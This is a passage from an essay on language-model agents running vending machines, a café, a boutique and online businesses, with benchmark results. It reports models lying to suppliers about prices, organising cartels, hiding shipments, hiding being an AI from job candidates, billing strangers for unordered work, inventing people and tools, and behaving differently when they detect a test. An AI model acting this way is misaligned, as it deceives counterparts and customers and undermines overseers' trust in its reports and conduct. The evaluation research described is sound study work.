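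So the test isolates planning, consistency and judgement about money. It leaves out nearly all the disorder of running a real shop. Deliveries enter the stock records automatically, and no employee steals a bag of chips on the way to the machine. It has nothing like the search for the 1,178 missing gallons. Its few surprises come from the programmers or from the model that writes the suppliers' emails.

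### How the early models lost the thread

In the first version, the score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person, who played for five hours through the same text interface without knowing the test beforehand, finished with $844. Four of the nine models averaged less than the $500 they started with.

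Sonnet's results varied widely between runs. In its best run, it tracked each product's stock and average daily sales, and noticed that drinks sold better at weekends, a pattern the human player missed. In its worst, it sold nothing. It believed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. Sonnet then decided that the business had collapsed and announced its closure. When the $2 fees continued, it tried to report them to the FBI as "automated cyber financial crime", and later claimed that a total of $24 had been stolen.

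Backlund and Petersson found that most of the failures began with the same mistake. The agent assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of the delivery date its supplier had given, and tried to load the machine, although the goods might not come until the afternoon. A person would have checked again that afternoon. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead accused its supplier of fraud, sent daily threats, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing the names of its tools as ordinary sentences instead of calling them. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of useless messages, when it noticed the date on an email.

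Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits didn't cause the breakdowns. The scaffold showed each model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so a model could use older information only if it had saved it and looked it up. They compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling, and the correlation across the nine models was only 0.167.

That correlation comes from only nine averages, so one model can change it a lot. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it to 0.81. Even the higher figure would be hard to interpret, because a model that does less each simulated day will take more days both to fill its memory and to get into trouble.

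On average, Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before, so a full memory can't explain their failures. The other seven models stopped 2 to 51 days after their memory filled, and some of them may have forgotten something important. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with different amounts of memory, and it did worse with more. That fits the way these runs went wrong, since a larger memory may only keep more of a model's own panicked emails in view.

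### A full year with worse suppliers

Andon Labs then made the test longer and harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it runs the business for 365 simulated days and is scored only on the money in its bank account at the end. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one thing and try to sell another. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

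Claude Opus 4.6 led in early 2026 with about $8,018. By September GPT-6 Astra had nearly doubled that. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead, according to the Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of the $63,000 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
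| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |

The gap between the top two is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average, so a few more runs could easily change their order. The difference between 2025 and 2026 is much clearer. Andon Labs finds that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. *A Definition of AGI* predicted that models without long-term memory would fail at jobs that need weeks of accumulated information, but good notes and reminders seem to be enough, at least for running a vending machine.

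The $63,000 in the last column is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a score that a person achieved. The test's designers know how its customers and suppliers work, which a player has to find out. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short guide to the test, treats the estimate as the level of a skilled human and concludes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of it. The only person with a published score in either version made $344 in 67 simulated days, or about $5 a day. The estimate works out at around $170 a day, and Gemini 4 Carbon makes about $44.

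That player was a beginner at an easier version, so the $5 figure is no fairer as a human standard than the $170 one. The estimate does show that the models make much less money than they could. We don't know whether an experienced shopkeeper would do better, but it would be fairly easy to find out. At the first player's pace, playing a full year would take about 27 hours. Ten shopkeepers could each play a year, without seeing the code, to give us a human baseline.

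Record scores have risen steadily but slowly. The line Andon Labs fits through them rises by $822 a month, and at that rate the leader would need nearly five more years to reach the estimated $63,000.

Fable 5.2's low place in the table is the most interesting result for the question of general intelligence. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends the model for the hardest and longest tasks and reports that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics. According to 新智元, in the vending test it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly, and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things. Despite its results in physics, it made about $6,900 less than Gemini 4 Carbon. This may be partly because it detected that it was being tested.

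Other researchers have simulated larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests with a supermarket, a cross-border shop, and up to four online stores that share a warehouse, and adds its own, in which an agent manages vending machines at several sites. It also notes that the final balance does little to explain why an agent succeeded. A model that earned $9,000 may have bought badly and sold well, or the reverse. The list doesn't include a gas station. A simulation of one should include a fuel gauge that is sometimes wrong.

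### Rivals, lies and price-fixing

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can undercut each other, trade stock or cooperate, but each has its own score. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, a generally illegal agreement among rivals to keep prices up, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. As Radio Royal reported, the model also raised its price for Kit Kats by 75% when a competitor ran short, which is ordinary business practice.

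Among later models, Opus 4.8 largely gave up deceptive and power-seeking tactics, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Fable 5, used them again. It planned to make a rival a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Over six runs, it paid its customers a total of $8.54.

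Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the most careful account of the lying. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Some of Opus 5.5's statements were clearly lies by this standard. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it paid $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price.

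GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 did improve on collusion, which it considered about thirty times and rejected every time.

This misconduct doesn't count against the models' intelligence, because inventing a price history that a supplier will believe requires planning ahead and keeping track of what the supplier knows. But it is poor judgement in a manager, since a real wholesaler may phone the previous distributor, and a lawsuit would cost money that the score doesn't subtract. The instructions probably made the misconduct worse, because Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged only on its bank balance. Still, models didn't need to lie to score well. In those September tests, GPT-6 Astra had the same instructions, never lied, and earned more than every model that did.

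### Models that recognise the test

Some of this behaviour may depend on the models knowing that the customers aren't real. Andon Labs' researchers thought Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that turned down an offer to collude because the rules of the simulation might punish it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused similar offers on ethical grounds. Only the ethical reason would still apply in a shop where nobody was watching.

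Fable 5.2 went furthest. 新智元 reports that it recalled the original Vending-Bench paper, including the detail that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, since the designers had put both into the simulation. But treating everything as a trick made it reluctant to take risks, which Andon Labs thinks explains only part of its poor result.

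*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides experimental evidence that such awareness changes what the model does. Given a task with an obvious way to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative, but the method is simple and would suit Vending-Bench well. Andon Labs could run the same year with and without such a line and compare the balances.

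Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity instead. In its safety audit of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little idea of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. The effect on the vending scores is unclear too. Opus 4.6 may have earned more because it believed nobody could get hurt and acted more ruthlessly, while Fable 5.2 may have earned less because it suspected a trap and became more cautious.

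A model that knows it's in a simulation can still be compared fairly with people, because a person playing a vending game also knows that it's a game. But that knowledge makes the result a less reliable guide to how the model would treat a real driver who wants a refund. Petersson made much the same point in a talk that AI Engineer published, and gave it as a reason for moving to real businesses, as Andon Labs and Anthropic had already done with a small shop in Anthropic's office.

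In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start online businesses with real money and real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 of the first businesses lost money over the 77 hours, and that the model with the smallest average loss made no sales. These results contrast with the simulation, where leading models reliably make thousands of dollars, but three days is too short to judge a business.

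### Paid work on a computer

Researchers can also avoid the need for a physical body by testing models on work that people are paid to do on a computer. Someone has already done each job, so researchers don't have to estimate what a human could achieve.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural designs and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

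*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the other large test from that time, gave almost the opposite impression. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experts in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, concluded that the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts' work.

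Both findings can be right because the work is different. A GDPval task is usually a self-contained piece of office work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and the model gets the necessary files at the start. A Remote Labor Index project is a whole commission, and many projects depend on video, sound or 3D design, where a single visible flaw can ruin the result. Humanity's First Exam found that even late-2026 models make most of their mistakes when looking at things. At a gas station, the monthly accounts would fit into GDPval, and new forecourt signs would belong in the Remote Labor Index. A model that could do only the accounts would still be useful to the manager.

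These scores are more than a year old and don't show how current models would do. Patwardhan and colleagues already saw steady improvement, and found that more reasoning, more context and a better scaffold all helped. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the state of the art in professional work when it launched the model in September 2026, but that compares it with other models, not with professionals.

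The research organisation METR measures something else, which is how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the human time of the tasks that it completes half the time. To find it, they fit a curve of roughly this form:

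$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extrapolating that pace gives a horizon of around 13 hours by December 2026, but Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might have sped up since 2024.

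A manager who failed at half of their tasks would not keep the job, so the horizon at a higher success rate matters more than the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the 80% horizon is much shorter. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 110 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data on 228 software tasks, treats the whole curve of success against task length as a more complete summary than a single horizon. It finds that how long a task takes people is a good guide overall to how hard it is for models, but the relationship has a kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

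A 13-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a model can run a gas station for 13 hours. METR's tasks are long because there is a lot to build or work out, and software can check the result at the end. Running a business takes a long time because the manager makes mostly small decisions and has to live with their consequences. A manager who orders too much milk on Monday has less money for fuel on Thursday. A player could get through a simulated vending year in about 27 hours only because the software supplies the consequences as soon as the player asks for the next day, while the manager of a real station has to wait for them.

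## Real businesses managed by language models

Since early 2025, language models have managed an office snack shop, a newspaper's vending machine, a café, a boutique and several online businesses, all with real money. In the shops and the café, the model made the decisions and people did the physical work. These are the closest examples so far to a model running a gas station with a human staff.

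| Business | Model in charge | Starting money | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in Anthropic's office, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | about a month, spring 2025 | Lost money |
| The same shop, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | – | later in 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom machine | Claude | – | late 2025 | Gave away its stock |
| Café in Stockholm | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | $21,000 to $28,000 | since April 2026 | Little cash left by June |
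| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | since April 2026 | No profit by August |
| Seven online businesses | Seven different models | $300 each | 72 hours, summer 2026 | No sales |

Andon Labs set up or helped set up all of these businesses except the online ones, so most of the evidence comes from one small company, its partner Anthropic, and the reporters who visited.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

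Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for products, kept notes, and dealt with customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler, and Claudius's email tool couldn't reach anyone else. The purchasing was partly simulated, but the customers and goods were real.

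Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a service for that. It also refused orders for harmful substances. But the shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop.

The biggest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other people then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and it bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid.

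Claudius also lost money, more slowly, through discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If a shop buys a drink for $2.00 and prices it at $2.50, a 25% discount brings the price down to $1.88, so the shop loses money on every sale. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

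On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees told it that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fools' Day, and its notes recorded an imaginary meeting at which security had told it the whole thing was a joke.

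Anthropic doesn't know what set this off, though it admits that parts of the setup had misled Claudius. For a shop owner, this is probably more worrying than the tungsten sales, because a rule against selling below cost would have prevented the losses on the cubes, but nobody would have anticipated the blazer episode and written a rule to prevent it.

Andon Labs soon ran more of these shops. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, run by six models, in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had more than 500 customers and more than $14,000 in total sales, about $2,000 per machine. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help.

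### Better tools, and a manager for the manager

In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported better results from the second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models and had software to track customers and orders. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it could set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order. By the end, the business rarely had a losing week and had expanded to include machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

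Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. When someone asked for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Human shop assistants benefit from checklists too. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at around the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a more intelligent model. Employees had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for discounts, which may have helped.

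Another change was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also subtracted incorrectly in one message, saying that $12,287.25 remained of a $15,000 sales target after sales of $2,649.20, when the right figure was $12,350.80.

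Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic suspects this is why they shared so many blind spots. A person, a different kind of model, or a few lines of ordinary software would check a model's decisions better than the same model would. A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work between it and Claudius.

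Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters run both versions of the setup in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. The agent also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

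Journalists looking for a story aren't typical customers, and neither are AI researchers, who tried to trick Andon Labs' machines several times a day. Most people who stop for fuel just want to get home. But if drivers could text the model managing a gas station, and one of them talked it into a free tank and posted the conversation online, many others would try the same thing within days.

### The café in Stockholm

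Andon Labs opened a café in the Vasastan district of Stockholm on 18 April 2026, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). The agent in charge, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and sent the baristas instructions over Slack. Landymore reports that its brief was only to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself.

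Mona handled most of the setup competently. It arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It also advertised for staff on LinkedIn, stating in the first line that an AI was doing the hiring. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that about 30 people applied, some of them with PhDs. Mona passed over the applicants with PhDs, then interviewed and hired Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee, which seems like a good choice. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Fortune (2026).

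Ordering supplies went much worse. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept going bad, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Willison found the anecdotes amusing but objected to experiments that waste the time of suppliers and the police.

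The early financial reports were fairly hopeful. After about two weeks, the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. According to an Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Mona seemed to be struggling to make a profit, but much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, and the hope was that the finances would level out. Between 50 and 80 customers came in each day, many of them out of curiosity.

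By June, a screen in the café showed that Mona had 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left of the original 300,000 (about $28,000). Nextgov/FCW calls the difference a 93.8% loss, which is a little unfair because the count began on 15 March, a month before the café opened, and so included setup costs. The balance was still falling, though, and dropped another 715 kronor (about $67) before lunch on the day of the visit.

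Andon Labs had by then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the place. Grzelczak noticed a change in management style. The earlier Mona had been relaxed, answered in its own time, and didn't push. The new one checked the stock down to the box, and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. But when the reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, there weren't any because Mona hadn't ordered them, and most of the rest of the menu was missing too.

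The new Mona did act on its staff's suggestions about small things. Grzelczak wanted a refrigerator for sandwiches, and Mona compared prices and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. When he pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, it agreed to stop making them ahead. One café can't show whether GPT-5.5 is a better manager than Gemini, since GPT-5.5 took over Gemini's nearly empty bank account and a business that was no longer new.

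The latest figures are the worst. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Sales and visitor numbers from the first two weeks suggest that customers spent roughly $5 to $8 each. Ten sales at those prices would bring in $80 at most, which wouldn't pay one barista for the day.

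Setup costs can't explain this, because they were long past. Some of the fall was probably novelty wearing off, which would have happened under any manager. But a good manager would have used the first weeks to turn curious visitors into regulars. The café had run out of most of its menu, which gave visitors less reason to come back.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco the same month. By then it considered vending machines too easy for the best models, according to FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood and gave an agent called Luna money, a corporate card, internet access, email and a phone line. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna also had security cameras, so it could see more than Claudius or Mona could.

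Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It found painters on the review site Yelp and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs, held interviews by phone and hired two full-time workers. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* notes that Luna didn't tell some candidates it was an AI when it thought disclosing it would hurt its chances of hiring them. AllMind's *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000* reports that Luna also made mistakes with the staff schedule on the opening weekend.

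The shop sold books, candles, prints, games and its own branded goods. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) said it looked like any other boutique with mediocre home decor. The main problem with the inventory was that the AI agent ordered too many candles, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported. The employees greeted customers and restocked the shelves.

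Outsiders can't easily check how much Luna decided by itself. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name replying to sceptics, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consulting a human "Board" about broken tools or strategy. An agent's description of its own independence isn't strong evidence, especially since models sometimes report meetings that never happened. Logs of who made each decision would be much better evidence.

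Stan describes the best-documented decision, the dismissal in August 2026 of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

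The headlines about a machine firing a human left out how much the shop still depended on people. A human had to notice a staff problem that most managers would have spotted in the first two weeks, and Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Andon Labs also formally employs all the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so Luna couldn't have put anyone out of work by itself.

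After four months the shop had made sales but no profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except as marketing for Andon Labs. Publicity can help the company whether or not the shop sells anything, which is a good reason to be careful about the anecdotes. But it doesn't explain the lack of profit, since free coverage in the national press ought to help a shop. The shop was still attracting attention late in the year, when a producer for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) went to talk to Luna and its staff.

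### Seven models with $300 each

Online businesses need no shelves or staff, so a model can do nearly everything itself. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a trial in which seven leading models each had 72 hours, an unlocked computer, a bank account with $300, an email address and a way to take payments. The models were told to make as much money as possible.

The agents made no money apart from $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100, and Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 running the models.

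Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audits programmers' code. It emailed unsolicited free reports until its email providers blocked it. It then found that Stripe, the payment company, sends its own email whenever someone issues an invoice, so it billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. It considered whether this was too aggressive, but concluded that the free reports made it a legitimate sales action. Grok collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a programmers' forum and offered to rewrite their résumés. One of them complained of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it found out, and cancelled the invoices.

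OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better, but its sales were no higher. Although it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, it couldn't find a customer in three days. It offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and sent 20 messages, but got no replies.

However, the seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors among them. Even if one visitor in fifty usually bought something, the chance of selling nothing to 11 people would be about 80%. So the trial is weak evidence about whether the services were any good. It does show that none of the models found an honest way to get people to look at the services, which is also the first problem human founders face.

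### Why the businesses went wrong

Memory loss is the most common explanation for the café's troubles. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, suggested that Mona repeated orders because the earlier ones had dropped out of its context window. Mona also booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. In a chess game with Grzelczak, it gave up after a few moves because it couldn't remember where the pieces were.

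But a larger memory might not have solved the problem. Luna's attendance policy was in its records the whole time, and it found the policy as soon as someone told it to look. Nothing reminded it to look when the employee came in late. A person who sees someone arrive at twenty past nine will usually think of the rule, but a model needs somebody to set up reminders, perhaps a weekly one to compare the timesheets with the policy. Notes and reminders were enough on Vending-Bench, but a vending machine has no employees and far fewer rules.

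Gullibility did the most damage in the offices. One of Andon Labs' machines, run by Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" at which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these offers, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit, which left him with $49,000 to spend without having paid anything. The agent also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

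After someone asked whether this was financially sensible, the agent wrote to Andon Labs that its orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40. It still counted the customer's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. It then cancelled the orders, so hardly any real money was lost. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often got it to act sensibly again, and both companies blame training that rewards models for being helpful. A model trained to please whoever is talking to it will tend to favour the customer over the owner, who usually isn't in the conversation. Different training may reduce this tendency, which has little to do with how well the model reasons.

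Claudius also made errors of judgement without anyone tricking it. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free, and didn't change course when a customer pointed this out. In the second phase, an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law against such deals. Few shopkeepers have heard of that law. But this mistake resembles the car wash one, because a language model has probably read about the law and could very likely have described it if asked.

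The agents were also often too passive. Someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius could have made $85 on the order, but it said only that it would keep the request in mind. In the whole first phase, it raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Waiting can be sensible when you have sent out offers and nobody has replied, but a person with $300 and a deadline would probably have tried something else. The Delphic oracle also lacks this kind of initiative.

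A lack of senses explains only some of the agents' mistakes. Mona scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the café was locked. The driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. An owner on holiday abroad couldn't have opened the door either, but would have realised that somebody had to. Mona also didn't need to see the kitchen to ask whether it had a stove before ordering 120 eggs. A lack of senses is a better excuse for not identifying the thieves when an employee reported thefts from the fridge. But Claudius's plan to message the thieves and ask for payment was still a bad one, as was its next idea, to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

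Models also made things up, often to satisfy a customer. For a time, Claudius told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when an Andon Labs employee questioned it, it gave the tool's name and listed its settings. Another agent, running on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing department and named its four members. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do this less. A gas station manager that falsely told the owner a tank had been inspected would be far more dangerous than one that bought too many napkins.

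### What is missing from the comparison

None of these trials compared the model with a human manager given the same shop, staff and money. Small businesses run by people often lose money at first too, particularly when they have just paid for equipment and a lease, so Mona's finances two weeks after opening may have looked much like those of any new café. Lukas Petersson told Fortune that people couldn't do much better than the model with the office vending machine. He may be right, but that is the opinion of someone who builds these agents, and it would be cheap to test.

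Nobody has counted the decisions that went right, either. Reporters write about mistakes like the 3,000 gloves, not about routine deliveries of milk. If Luna makes 40 decisions a day, it would have made nearly 5,000 in its first four months, and the public knows about perhaps a dozen of the bad ones. The true number of errors is surely higher, but nobody has published it. Employees and Andon Labs' staff also caught some mistakes before they did harm, including an email to MIT in which a vending machine's agent tried to license new algorithms. Anthropic says that even in the second phase its agents needed a great deal of human support.

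Having to create a business from nothing probably made Mona's and Luna's jobs harder, and Luna also had to work out what anyone might want from it. A gas station that is already open has a sign by the road, regular customers and a product they need every week. A model that took one over could choose candles badly and still keep the pumps running, as long as it remembered what it had ordered and made sure someone was there to let the fuel truck in.

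## Robots in homes, shops and streets

The café in Stockholm and the shop in San Francisco had people to carry the boxes. A model without staff needs a robot for that work. Robots that use a language model usually have it decide what to do and have a separate program control their movements, because these are very different problems. When such a robot fails in a shop, the language model may not be the cause.

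### Planner and controller

If a customer asks a robot for a bag of chips, the planner, a language model, works out that the robot should go to the snack shelf, take the bag off its hook and bring it to the counter. The controller makes the movements. It is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a short instruction into gripper positions and joint angles. The planner can spend several seconds choosing a shelf, but the controller has to keep adjusting the arm while it moves.

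The controller that moves a robot also has to send information back to the planner. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot pairs a planner called Genie Master with a controller called GO-3 Preview. According to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), the controller in older designs couldn't send the planner the reason a bag had failed to catch on its hook. AgiBot's system does, so the planner can try something else, such as looking through the camera on the robot's wrist.

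In 2025 robot companies were using planners much smaller than the leading models, partly because small models answer faster. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) took this as a sign that demonstrations like unloading a dishwasher depended on the controller, and that better reasoning wouldn't yet have helped.

Some researchers think general intelligence has to be shown through a body. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, predict that most careful researchers won't accept that a system is an AGI until it has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in surroundings that nobody has arranged for it. They consider the objection that moving a body is robotics rather than intelligence, which is roughly the view of Chen and colleagues, and answer that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language from the definition. Their better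 argument is that a planner can't choose a workable route without knowing how tall the robot is, how low the ceiling is and how much weight the floor can take. A bad plan can therefore reveal ignorance about the physical world even if the controller is flawless.

### Moravec's paradox

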